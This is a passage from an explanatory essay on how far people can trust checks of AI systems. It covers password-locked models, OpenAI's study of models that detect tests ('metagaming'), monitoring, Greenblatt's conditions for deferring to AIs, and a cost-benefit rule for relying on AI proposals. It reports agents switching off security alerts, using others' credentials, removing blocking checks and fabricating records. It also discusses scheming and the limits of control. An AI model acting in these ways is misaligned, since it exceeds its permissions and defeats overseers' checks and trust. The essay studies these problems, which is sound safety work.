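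Results so far are mixed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that training password-locked models on one subject often restored a hidden ability in others, but the models had already learned those other subjects. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that carried over well to other tests only when the agents had optimised for several benchmarks. Both studies used tasks with clear scores, so neither shows what happens when work is hard to check.

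This check requires the most trust because people can't directly measure success on the tasks they care about. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts when skills carry over to those tasks or a way to judge the hard-to-check work. A good enough method of scalable oversight would let them test whether the training had worked, which would take less effort than using the method to score every answer during training.

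### Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. *How we measure alignment*, published by OpenAI in December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, a habit OpenAI calls "metagaming". These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite, since a model might behave better when it detects that it is being watched. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on the purpose the model attributes to the test.

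Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. If one model ignores 4% of warnings in a test and another ignores 2%, the second is probably the safer choice, but their rates in real use might be 2% and 1%, or something else. A test like this is more useful for choosing between two models than for deciding whether either is safe enough. Another model might behave better in tests than in real use, and so look safer than it is.

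OpenAI also uses two other sources of evidence. One is monitoring models at work inside the company, where it can see mistakes that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction applied to them too. But monitoring can miss misbehaviour, and some failures are too rare to appear without very long observation. OpenAI also notes that its researchers use models differently from other people, so what it sees internally may not apply elsewhere.

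To find rarer failures, OpenAI has AI auditors search for situations that make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and secretly replacing lost records with made-up ones. Such a search can show that a dangerous behaviour exists, but if the auditors find nothing, they may have missed the situation that triggers it.

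OpenAI also replays real conversations with new models and uses another model to simulate the tools. This makes tests more realistic, but a model may still detect inconsistencies in the simulation. More capable models detect more of them, so OpenAI has to keep improving its tests and checking them against real use. It says evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

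### Greenblatt's conditions for handing over

Greenblatt considers a much greater degree of reliance in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. By "deferring", he means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other serious risks and making strategic decisions. He would want the AIs to meet three conditions:

- They are not scheming against people.
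- They faithfully pursue people's interests even on huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check.
- They have the necessary skills, including foreseeing safety problems and making good decisions when feedback is poor or absent.

Existing checks can't establish all of this. In the essay, Greenblatt mostly sets aside scheming and assumes that AIs don't behave differently when they know they are being tested. Even under these assumptions, he thinks it may be hard to tell whether an AI is good enough to defer to.

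He doesn't think the first such AIs have to be perfect. If they are good enough, they could make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors could do the same for theirs. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it would be to reach the starting point. If it went well, he thinks the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over rival projects. But improving the next generation is itself a task that people can't easily check, and an AI whose aims were slightly wrong might pass them on to its successors.

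Greenblatt recommends deferring only to AIs that are barely capable enough to take over safety research, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and may be more likely to scheme. People could also defer on only some tasks. For example, AIs might run the research while people kept making the strategic decisions. He says that a rushed handover would be extremely risky and that having more time would be much better.

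### Three proposals compared

How much checking a proposal needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose that relying on a correct proposal brings a gain of B, that relying on a wrong one brings a loss of C, and that after all the checks there is still a chance q that the proposal is wrong. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if:

q < B / (B + C)

The table applies this rule to three proposals, with invented numbers.

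| | Fix for a bug in a program | New training method | Claim that a new AI system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | Software tests and a trial run | Hidden tests and independent replication | Proofs about parts of the system, tests, audits and debate |
| What the checks may miss | Cases that no test covers | Rare failures and unfamiliar situations | Behaviour once the system can do serious harm |
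| Cost of an error | A new bug, usually easy to undo | A wasted training run or a flawed model | Possibly a catastrophe that nobody can undo |
| Loss compared with gain | 5 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| Highest acceptable chance of error | 17% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Chance of error after checking | 2.4% | 29% after hidden tests, 4% after replication | About 1% to 9% |

Suppose that 80% of the AI's bug fixes are right, and that the tests accept all of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 2.4% of the fixes that pass are wrong (0.02/0.82). A programmer can reasonably use a fix that passes, keeping the old version in case something goes wrong. A fix to a program that controls a hospital ventilator would need much stronger checks, because an error could kill someone.

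Suppose that only 20% of the training methods the AI proposes work. If the hidden tests also accept a tenth of the bad ones, 29% of the methods that pass are bad, which is too many. If an independent replication also accepts a tenth of the remaining bad ones, the share falls to 4%. The company could then try a method that passes both checks on a model too weak to do serious harm, and watch for side effects before using it more widely.

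The last row, on the claim that a new system is safe, uses the earlier example of ten tests that may share a flaw. Even a 1% risk is far above 0.01%, and more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The AI's assessment may still suggest new experiments or reveal a danger that people had missed. People can act more readily on its warnings than on its reassurances, because an unnecessary delay usually does much less harm than a catastrophe.

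The company can also reduce the harm from being wrong. If it gave the system to a few closely monitored users and could shut it down at any time, the loss might fall from 10,000 times the gain to 20 times. The highest acceptable chance of error would then be about 5%, and a remaining risk of 1% would be low enough. But this works only while people can contain the system. Greenblatt expects control to become infeasible once AI systems are capable enough, and a limited release of such a system could then do as much harm as a full one.
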